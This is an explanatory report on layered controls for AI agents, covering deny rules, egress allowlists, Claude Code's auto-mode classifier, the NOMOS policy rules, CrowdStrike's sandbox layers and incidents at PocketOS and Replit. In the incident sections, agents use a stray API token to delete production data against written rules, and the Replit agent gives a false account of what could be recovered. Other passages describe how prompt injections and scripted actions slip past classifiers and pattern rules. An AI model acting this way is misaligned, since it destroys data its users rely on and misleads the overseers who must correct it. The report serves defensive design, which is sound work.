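A classifier can assess what a command would do. For example, if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode evaluates the script's contents. However, Anthropic found that it missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions.

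Only permissions set on the data itself can block routes to it that nobody anticipated. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can let an account read and add rows without letting it delete them. Only a table's owner and a few accounts with higher privileges can drop the table, so the agent shouldn't log in as the owner. Branch protection on a code host works similarly, because the host rejects a prohibited push even if the agent's harness allowed it.

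These permissions can be coarser than the company would like. An account allowed to update customer records can also overwrite all of them with blanks. The protection also fails if the agent picks up a more powerful credential. The agent in Anthropic's log that searched configuration files for access tokens had taken a step toward this.

If an agent needs permission to delete things, the company can make deletion reversible. Under delayed deletion, the service marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set time. Amazon's key-management service, for instance, waits 7 to 30 days before destroying an encryption key, and an administrator can cancel during that period. The key stops working immediately, which may cause an outage, but the outage makes it more likely that someone notices in time to cancel. The company can also keep a protected backup, which is a copy that the agent's credentials can't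 change or delete, preferably in a separate account. Restoring it takes time and loses any changes made since the last copy. Neither measure helps much if the agent's account can shorten the delay or erase the backups.

### MCP's "destructive" annotation

A company with hundreds of connector tools needs to know which ones are destructive before it can write rules for them. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server's author can attach annotations to each tool, as the standard's maintainers explain in a post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. For tools that do change something, `destructiveHint` indicates whether the changes may be destructive or are only additions.

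By default, a client (the software that connects to the server) should assume that an unlabeled tool changes things and may be destructive. But many servers don't label their tools, and clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

A server can annotate a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, so the standard requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for Java programmers, says clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers. According to the maintainers, most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it.

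That advice may be slightly too strict. A server that falsely labels a tool destructive causes an unnecessary confirmation prompt, while one that falsely labels a tool read-only may remove a necessary prompt. A company could reasonably let annotations from any server add restrictions, but let only annotations from servers it runs itself remove them.

Even an accurate annotation describes a tool as a whole, so a general query tool gets the same label whether the agent is reading one row or deleting the table. The Model Context Protocol recommends using annotations for things like confirmation prompts and policy engines, and relying on deterministic controls for guarantees.

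### Auto mode's block rules

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code still applies the company's deny rules first. It then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another default.

Anthropic originally gave the classifier more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

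- destroying or leaking data, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history
- weakening security, such as disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions
- crossing trust boundaries, such as running code from outside repositories or searching for usable credentials
- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as deploying to production or changing jobs the agent didn't create

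The current list is longer and more precise about deletion. According to Anthropic, auto mode now stops the agent from running `terraform destroy` and similar commands, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and removing databases and other stateful resources that it didn't create and the user didn't name. But the current rules allow pushes straight to a project's main branch in the repository where the agent is working, which the original rules blocked. A company that wants a person to approve those pushes has to add an ask rule.

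The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removed tool results, where planted instructions are most likely to be. The classifier therefore lacks some facts, and Claude Code supplies a few of them separately. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

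Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later addition called hard denies, which a user's request can't override. The classifier now applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. A hard deny blocks the action whatever the user has said.
2. A soft deny blocks the action unless an exception or the user's own request clears it.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft deny.
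4. If the user directly and specifically asked for the action, that request overrides any remaining soft deny.

A vague request isn't enough. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

The built-in hard deny covers only data exfiltration. Destructive actions are soft denies, so the agent can delete something if the user specifically asks it to. This makes some sense, since people often have good reasons to delete things but seldom to send company secrets to a stranger. But a company that never wants an agent to delete production databases can't rely on the defaults, or on adding its own soft deny, which any developer can override with an allow entry.

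A custom hard deny is firmer, but it still depends on the classifier recognizing the action. It applies only in auto mode, and a user can switch to another mode and approve the action there. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in managed settings, which applies in every mode. That rule relies on pattern matching, though, and has the same gaps. For a production database, the company should also withhold the permission in the database itself.

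If an administrator writes a custom list of soft or hard denies and leaves out the entry `"$defaults"`, the custom list replaces Anthropic's built-in rules instead of adding to them.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason (usually the name of the rule) and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. The task then continues. Anthropic chose this because the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions, and those mistakes shouldn't end a long task. Agentao also instructs the model not to attempt a denied action by other means.

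The model may not follow these instructions, so auto mode also counts how many times the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Companies can't change either limit.

That safeguard is weaker in unattended runs. In Anthropic's original design, such a run ended when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working, unless the operator has connected a tool that can answer permission requests. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying other routes after twenty blocks. Claude Code can run a company's own script whenever the classifier denies an action, and a sensible script would count denials and alert someone.

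### Forbidden rules and preconditions

These rules depend on facts, such as whether a database is in production or whether the user confirmed. When the harness doesn't have a fact, what happens depends on the form of the rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written company policy into rules of two forms: forbidden rules, which block a call while a condition is true, and preconditions, which block a call until a condition is true.

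A rule for a destructive tool can be written as a prohibition, such as "never delete a database marked as production", or as a precondition, such as "delete a database only if it is marked as a test copy". Both give the same result when the database is labeled correctly, but an unlabeled database can be deleted under the prohibition and not under the precondition. For destructive tools, the precondition is usually the better choice. It would also stop an agent from deleting a shared resource that it wrongly believes is left over from testing. Similarly, when auto mode can't work out what a forced delete would remove, it blocks the command until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it out.

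NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't establish that the user approved a payment just by saying so. This avoids the weakness in Agentao's confidence example. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so if a change fails, the agent has to ask again before retrying.

A language model drafts the rules from the policy, and many of the drafts don't work. For example, a retail policy required customers to be authenticated first, and the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until that happened, including the two tools that authenticate customers. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline policy and 7 of 53 for the retail policy. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

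Other faulty rules work as written but block the wrong thing. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the system turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old sessions. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. Any company that has kept its agents' logs can run the same test on a new deny rule.

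The main experiment used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that come with written policies. A small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the NOMOS rules. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so the count didn't depend on the NOMOS rules being tested. They also tested prompt injection on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, another benchmark.

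| Measure | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline: state-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail: state-changing calls that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking: successful prompt injections | 46.5% | 0% |
| Banking: tasks completed when there was no attack | 79.2% | 70.8% |

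The agent's most common violation was making an irreversible change without the confirmation the policy required. Part of the improvement depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. If one confirmation can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the rates with it are 2.6% for the airline and 5.3% for retail.

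The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 with the rules in place compared with 353 without them. It still completed somewhat more tasks, because a forbidden cancellation usually makes the task fail in this benchmark. That gain was not statistically significant for single attempts, but it was when the agent had to succeed on the same task two, three or four times. The change in retail was not significant. More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules.

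Yu and colleagues also compared their airline rules with a language model that reviewed each state-changing call. Task completion did not differ significantly between the two. The reviewing model lengthened sessions by 74% on average, while the fixed rules took a few microseconds per decision.

The banking result of zero is weaker evidence than it appears. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own, and they revised the banking policy after watching ordinary runs. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the rules still allowed the agent to send an unwanted payment to someone the customer had paid before. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, the agent carried out deletions ordered by the attacker in 1.6% of attacked runs on AgentDojo's office tasks, although the attacks didn't reach their goals.

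The rules also blocked legitimate work, cutting completion by 76 percentage points on one group of AgentDojo tasks. This happens when an agent has to act on information it found by reading. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. NOMOS blocked the payment because an account number planted by an attacker would have looked the same.

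## Why designers combine the controls

Egress controls and deny rules both have gaps. A hostname allowlist permits an upload to a stranger's account on an approved service, and a deny rule written for one deletion command misses a script that does the same thing. Two arguments still favor using them together. The coverage argument is that the controls stop different harms. The redundancy argument is that both can stop some of the same harms, so one may catch what the other misses. The coverage argument only requires each control to work on its own kind of harm, while the redundancy argument also requires that the two don't usually fail together.

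### Coverage and redundancy

The table describes a setup in which the proxy decrypts traffic and can apply rules to each request, and the deny rules match tool names and command patterns.

| Action | Egress control | Deny rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a local project folder | No effect, because the deletion sends no traffic | Blocks the usual commands |
| Upload a file to an unknown host from a script | Blocks it | Usually misses it |
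| Email a customer file through an approved mail connector | Usually misses it, because the connector is on the allowlist | Blocks it if a rule names the connector's send tool |
| Delete a cloud database with the provider's standard command | Blocks it if a request rule forbids deletions | Blocks it |
| Delete the same database from a script | Blocks it if a request rule forbids deletions | Usually misses it |
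| Overwrite customer records with blanks through a permitted update tool | No effect | No effect |

Coverage is the reason to combine the controls for the local deletion and the scripted upload, where only one control can help, and for the email, where the deny rule rather than the egress control prevents a disclosure. For the cloud database, the two controls provide redundancy only if the egress policy is detailed enough. A plain hostname allowlist would allow both deletions. Even a rule on method and path can fail, because some cloud services put the operation's name in the request body.

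Neither control protects the customer records from being overwritten. The company would need narrower database permissions or a backup that the agent can't change.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a company's agents make 1,000 harmful attempts, of which 600 would disclose data and 400 would destroy something. The egress control stops 95% of the disclosures and 30% of the destructive actions. The deny rules stop 40% of the disclosures and 85% of the destructive actions.

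| Attempts that succeed | Disclosures | Destructive actions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Egress control alone | 30 | 280 | 310 |
| Deny rules alone | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Both, if they fail independently | 18 | 42 | 60 |

With both controls in place, an attempt succeeds only if both miss it. The egress control misses 5% of disclosures and the deny rules miss 60%. If those failures are independent, both controls miss 3% of the 600 disclosures, which is 18. For destructive actions, the egress control misses 70% and the deny rules miss 15%, so under the same assumption both miss 10.5% of the 400 actions, which is 42.

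Most of the benefit of combining the controls doesn't depend on the strong assumption that their failures are independent. At worst, the deny rules catch none of the 30 disclosures that pass the egress control, and the egress control catches none of the 60 destructive actions that pass the deny rules. That would leave 90 successful attempts, compared with 310 with the egress control alone. Coverage therefore reduces the total from 310 to 90, and redundancy reduces it further to 60 if the failures are independent.

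Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula. They were considering a pair of intrusion detectors (programs that look for signs of an attack), but the mathematics is the same for any two controls:

`P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)`

Q_A and Q_B are the overall miss rates of controls A and B. θ_A and θ_B are the chances that A and B, respectively, miss a particular attack, and they vary from one attack to the next. Their covariance is positive if the controls tend to miss the same attacks and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

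In the invented example, the overall miss rates are 31% and 42%. Multiplying them gives 13%, or 130 successful attempts out of 1,000. The covariance is about −7 percentage points, which lowers the total to 60. It is negative because each control tends to catch the attempts that the other misses.

The two best controls therefore don't necessarily make the best pair. In the example, the egress control is better on its own than the deny rules, but combining the two leaves only 60 successful attempts. Adding a second, equally good egress control instead would leave about 198, nearly all of them destructive, even if the two egress controls failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. To do that, a company has to measure miss rates separately for each type of attack, because an overall average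 hides the differences.

### When one fault disables both controls

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several controls at once. Claude Code, for example, can read both its deny rules and its sandbox's network allowlist from the same managed settings, so a laptop that never receives those settings could lack both.

Suppose a fault of this kind disables both controls in 2% of sessions, and the harmful attempts are spread evenly across sessions. All 20 attempts in the faulty sessions succeed. In the other sessions, about 59 succeed, so the total rises from 60 to about 79, and a quarter of those come from the fault.

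As the controls improve, the fault causes a larger share of the successful attempts. If the company halved every miss rate in the example, about 35 attempts would succeed, 20 of them because of the fault. Better rules can't bring the total below 20, so to go lower the company would have to find the fault or enforce one of the controls somewhere the fault doesn't affect, such as in the corporate network.

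Controls can also fail together without sharing any component, because the people who build them make the same mistakes. The classic evidence comes from software engineering. Some designers hoped to make systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

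Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so about 126 times.

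Several programmers misunderstood the same parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles as if that were the same as comparing the angles, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points forming an angle of 180 degrees lie on a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

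This was one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded only that calculations assuming independence could overstate the value of redundancy. When some supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misstated the work. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that experiments can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail.

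Egress controls and deny rules differ from each other more than those 27 programs did. Egress controls check network requests and deny rules check tool calls, so there is no particular reason to expect an odd command that evades a deny rule's pattern to evade the proxy too. The bigger risk is that the same team writes both policies from the same list of concerns and leaves the same thing out of both. Adding a human reviewer may help less than expected, since in a test by Anthropic, people caught very few of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed.

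### How the controls protect each other

So far, each control has been a separate filter. In practice, a control can also depend on another to keep it working.

Anthropic argues for combining controls in Claude Code's sandbox, which limits both the files an agent can change and the hosts it can reach. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without the file limit, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. The network limit is software running on the same machine, so an agent that could change any file there might be able to change the limit.

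Egress controls and deny rules can also protect each other. A deny rule can refuse commands that stop the proxy or delete its logs. The egress control can block the agent from reaching the cloud metadata service, where it might obtain a stronger credential and use it to delete things by a route the deny rules don't cover.

These controls don't work if the agent can edit the policy that defines them. A deny rule against editing the policy file relies on pattern matching and can miss some edits, so it's safer to store the policy where the agent's account has no write permission. The Kubernetes design by Podala Narasimha applies this to cloud permissions. The platform team owns the settings that link each agent to its cloud account, so an agent that can edit its own part of the cluster can't give itself more access.

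Policy can also come from someone outside the company. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run on a developer's machine before the developer agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker could use a malicious project's settings to run code. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before using those settings.

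Any component that can grant exceptions is another weak point. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can lead that process to run something unsandboxed. The first version of Claude Cowork had no such process, because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code the agent runs still stays inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic judged the loss of security to be minimal.

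### CrowdStrike's seven layers

The security company CrowdStrike runs agents that look for vulnerabilities and imitate attackers. It therefore has to contain agents that are deliberately good at breaking into things. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers:

| Layer | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Network | Puts agents on a separate network with default-deny egress and proxies that inspect and log traffic |
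| 2. Virtual machine | Gives each harness a disposable machine that operators can restore from a snapshot |
| 3. Containers | Separates the agent's work from the harness and limits what it can ask of the operating system |
| 4. Process limits ("ward") | Restricts the agent to listed folders and network destinations, and keeps credentials at a proxy |
| 5. Tool-call check ("ward-mcp") | Refuses any connector tool that isn't on an allowlist, and checks the arguments of those that are |
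| 6. Command check ("Baywatch") | Allows, logs, escalates or refuses each shell command |
| 7. Resource limits | Caps the number of calls, running time, computing power and spending |

The first four layers are nested, so an agent has to get through all of them to escape. The tool-call and command checks are side by side, and each covers one way the agent can act. The resource limits apply everywhere.

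CrowdStrike sorts actions into three lists. Individual teams may make the lists stricter but can't silently relax them.

- **Blocked:** pushing code to a remote repository, publishing packages, opening public issues, sending web requests from the command line to outside hosts, wiping a disk, shutting down a machine, and any tool call that isn't on the allowlist.
- **Escalated to a person:** deleting large folders in the workspace, installing system packages, widening the sandbox, raising a spending limit, and changing any policy file or harness setting. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses the action.
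- **Allowed:** building and testing software, local version control, editing files in permitted folders, and contacting listed destinations through the proxy.

These controls put more barriers in the way of disclosure than of destruction. An agent that tries to upload a file to an unknown host from the command line has to get past the command check, the process's own proxy and the outer firewall. Those three controls check different things, so they probably provide real redundancy. Layers 1 to 4 are designed to let an agent change files in its workspace, which makes it easier for the agent to delete them. If the command check doesn't recognize the deletion, CrowdStrike has to recover the files from a snapshot.

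CrowdStrike admits several weaknesses in its controls. The command check matches patterns, so an unfamiliar command could get past it. The process limits don't protect against an attack on the operating system's kernel, which is why CrowdStrike always uses them with containers and virtual machines. Human approval helps only if the reviewer reads the request. Resource limits can't distinguish a large legitimate job from a malicious one.

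CrowdStrike admits that the tool-call and command checks don't back each other up, which contradicts its broader claim that other layers catch any failure in one. An agent that found a way to act without tool calls or commands would bypass both checks, and only the containment layers would remain. CrowdStrike requires a new check for each new way of acting before it approves a harness.

CrowdStrike's claim that exfiltration is "impossible" at the network layer is also too strong. Every egress layer has to allow the model provider's API, so adding more layers that check only the hostname would not have stopped the Cowork leak.

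According to CrowdStrike, none of its offensive agents has escaped its intended sandbox. That is encouraging given what these agents do, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of tests or escape attempts, and some layers may be switched off in a given experiment. The setup is also easier to contain than most business deployments because CrowdStrike uses simulated systems in place of anything resembling production and keeps live production secrets out. A billing agent needs the real customer database, and isolating the agent won't protect records it has permission to change.

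### Controls close to the data

OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment system should enforce its own payment threshold. The five boundaries in OpenAI's guide make a useful framework for comparing CrowdStrike's design with the Kubernetes one:

| OpenAI's boundary | CrowdStrike | Kubernetes design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and orchestration: guide the agent's plans | States the policy in the prompt but doesn't rely on it | Separates the agent that reads untrusted text from the one that plans actions |
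| Agent and tool: check each action against the task | Tool-call and command checks | A gateway that checks each tool call and its arguments |
| Resource and destination: enforce limits near the data | Simulated systems instead of production | Rules at the server that controls the cluster |
| Runtime and network: limit execution and destinations | Layers 1 to 4 | Sandboxes and default-deny egress |
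| Detection and response: spot unsafe activity and intervene | Logs the agent can't change, and a review when it keeps hitting limits | System monitoring, audit logs and a rehearsed shutdown |

The Kubernetes design has the most explicit redundancy. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a log to shut down a shop's checkout service by reducing the number of running copies to zero. The agent that reads the log passes the planning agent a summary marked as quoted data. If the planning agent still follows the instruction, the gateway rejects the call because the requested number of copies is zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's control server applies its own rule against zero copies. Podala Narasimha duplicates the rule deliberately, because the gateway can reject the call earlier and has more information about the request, while the control server also stops an agent that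 bypasses the gateway with a stolen credential.

The duplicate rule protects against a broken gateway but not against a badly chosen rule. Reducing a busy service from fifty copies to one would satisfy both rules but could still cause an outage, although in production the gateway would hold that request for a person to approve. Both rules come from the same idea of what could go wrong, so the problem resembles the one Knight and Leveson found.

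Under the sample policy, an agent needs approval to delete workloads in development or staging, and the control server blocks it from deleting them in production. The agent can instead propose the deletion as a change to a shared configuration repository. After a person reviews and merges the proposal, separate software carries it out. The company can still delete things when it has good reason to, but the agent can't do it alone, and the repository's history makes it easier to restore the previous configuration.

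Podala Narasimha also rates each layer against ten threats. Network restrictions and the handling of secrets are the main defenses against data theft. The gateway and the control server's rules are the main defenses against misuse of tools, and network restrictions contribute nothing against such misuse. These ratings match the coverage argument, but they are the author's judgment, not measurements. The paper proposes a better test: switch off the outer layers one at a time and check that the next layer stops the harm by itself. A company could run this test on its own deployment. It should also check the settings that all the layers share, since switching layers off one at a time won't reveal a fault that disables several together.

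### What official guidance recommends

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance includes the example of a hypothetical patching agent that deletes its own firewall logs. According to TechInformed, it calls for human approval of actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and lists both network egress and the deletion of critical records as examples. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and checking agents' reports against system logs with several independent monitoring systems.

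A coding agent may make hundreds of network connections in one task, and a person asked to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests. An allowlist is a practical alternative because a person approves each destination once, in advance. Agents delete critical records less often, so a person can reasonably review each deletion.

NIST is still writing its guidance on agents. It plans a series of "overlays", which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular uses. The project covers both single agents and systems of several agents. In its January outline, NIST (2026) plans to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the whole series in 2027.

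The general catalog, SP 800-53, already contains most of the relevant ideas. It includes default deny for network traffic and a requirement that two people authorize the destruction of backups. It recommends using different technologies, under "heterogeneity", so that one flaw doesn't affect everything. It also states that layered controls should reinforce one another. None of this was written for agents, so companies have to work out for themselves which controls apply to a shell or a connector.

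OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, calls the problem "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications. It distinguishes tools that can do more than the task requires, permissions that are too broad, and consequential actions that nobody has to approve. It advises avoiding open-ended tools such as a shell where a narrower tool would do, and having the affected system rather than the model decide whether an action is permitted. It treats logging and rate limits as ways to reduce damage, not prevent it.

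All three bodies support layering, but none of them gives miss rates or tells a company how much a second control is worth.

### The dispute over classifiers

People who agree on layering controls disagree about whether a model should be one of the layers. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that deterministically restricts file access and network connections.

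He also pointed out that auto mode's default rules let the agent install any package the project already listed, which wouldn't protect a user if someone had tampered with a new version of that package. LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting to language models, had been attacked this way that same morning. An egress allowlist might not stop the installation either, because it would include the package registry, but it could stop the malicious code from sending stolen data to an unlisted host.

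The objection to non-determinism is strongest when an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with twenty tries has a 64% chance of success. With three tries, the chance is 14%, so auto mode's limits on repeated blocks matter. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier's input can include earlier ones, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal. A deterministic rule produces the same result every time, so a company can test it once and rely on that test until the configuration changes.

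A deterministic rule can still be wrong, however. Cowork's allowlist let files through whenever the address was approved, even if they were going to the wrong account.

Anthropic defends classifiers partly on practical grounds. Sandboxes are safe but take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability. Tasks that need the network or the host machine also break the isolation. Many users respond by switching off permission checks, and Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for them. It acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

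Classifiers can also check whether the user authorized an action, which a sandbox can't do. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier flagged the mismatch and blocked the action. A sandbox that permitted changes to cloud roles would have allowed it, and a rule against granting that role would have worked only if someone had thought to write it.

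A classifier can also miss an attack that controls on the environment could stop. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out credentials. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment could have helped, such as blocking the upload or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

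A classifier may also share some weaknesses with the agent it checks. Auto mode's classifier may have done so at launch, when both were Claude models. But the classifier doesn't see tool results, so text planted in them can't mislead it directly.

Anthropic and Willison are closer than they seem. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Willison had often complained that vendors document their sandboxes too thinly to be trusted, but he later praised Anthropic's published account of its own. They still disagree about the default, because a user who turns on auto mode without a sandbox gets a probabilistic control, and Willison wants a firm boundary.

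A workable rule from OpenAI's guide is that a model's judgment should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. By that standard, a company could let a classifier decide whether an agent may delete an old branch that someone can restore, but should not rely on a classifier alone to protect the production database.

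## What incident reports show

Published accounts of real damage usually describe the task, the harmful action and the loss, but not what would have happened under different controls. Nobody has rerun the two best-known deletions, at PocketOS and on Replit, with an egress control or a deny rule switched on, so any answer about what would have stopped them is an inference.

### The PocketOS deletion

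PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), the widely used coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before release. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

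The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request from the shell. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume were gone.

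The only safeguards Crane describes in PocketOS's own setup were written instructions. Cursor's system prompt and the project's rules both told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Afterwards, the agent quoted these rules to Crane and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with an honest mistake during an overeager action.

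Railway's version, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the same sequence of events as Crane's but differs on the token and the loss. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer narrower tokens, but the token creation process didn't make that option obvious, and the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

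Crane published his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could use was three months old. Renters were arriving to collect cars, and PocketOS's customers had no record of them. He spent that Saturday helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and on Sunday, after a weekend of disruption and emergency work, Crane announced that the data was back. He and Railway's chief executive both said publicly that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

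A hostname allowlist probably wouldn't have stopped the deletion. PocketOS ran on Railway, so an agent working on its staging environment could easily have had Railway on its allowlist. Rules on method and path wouldn't have helped much either, because Railway's API takes the operation's name from the request body, so deleting a volume would have looked the same under those rules as adding a domain. A proxy that accepted only the session's own credential, as in Anthropic's fix for Cowork, would have rejected the stray token.

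The usual deny rules would probably have failed too. A rule against Railway's delete command, or against a delete tool in a connector, wouldn't have matched a web request that the agent wrote itself. CrowdStrike's broader rule, which blocks all command-line web requests to outside hosts, would have matched, but an agent that had already searched for a token might then have tried sending the request from a script.

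Controls at Railway would have been the most reliable protection. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on disk. This is a better way to connect an agent, but it wouldn't have restrained one that still had access to a shell and a powerful token.

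### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform that hosts an app, its database and the coding agent that builds it. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that after nine days of work he told the agent to freeze the code, and returned to find that it had erased the database. Dhaka Stream reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

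The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could still restore. After an incident, a company should check its backups itself rather than rely on the agent to say what is recoverable.

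There were two safeguards, the freeze and the backups, but the freeze was only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". Tom's Hardware reports that Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones after the incident. Replit also added a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

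A network rule blocking the development agent from the production database would have worked here, and Masad's separation should have much the same effect. An egress control for outside websites would not have helped, because the agent and the database were on the same platform.

A deny rule could also have stopped the deletion without recognizing the specific command. Lemkin's freeze existed only in the conversation. If the harness had recorded it in the session's state, a simple rule could have refused every change until he lifted it. Such a rule is easier to get right than a list of destructive database commands because it doesn't have to distinguish a deletion from a harmless edit.

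### Cyera's catalogue

The PocketOS and Replit incidents became famous partly because they were dramatic. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera, covers a larger set of incidents. The researchers started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and practitioner reports. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the records, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous AI system did harm in a company's production systems without any attacker.

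Real-world damage is the largest category, with 137 cases. Of these, 65 (47%) involved deleted data or destroyed code, although the accompanying chart gives 69. The share of deletions among all 188 cases can't be calculated from the published numbers, because the three main categories hold 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218.

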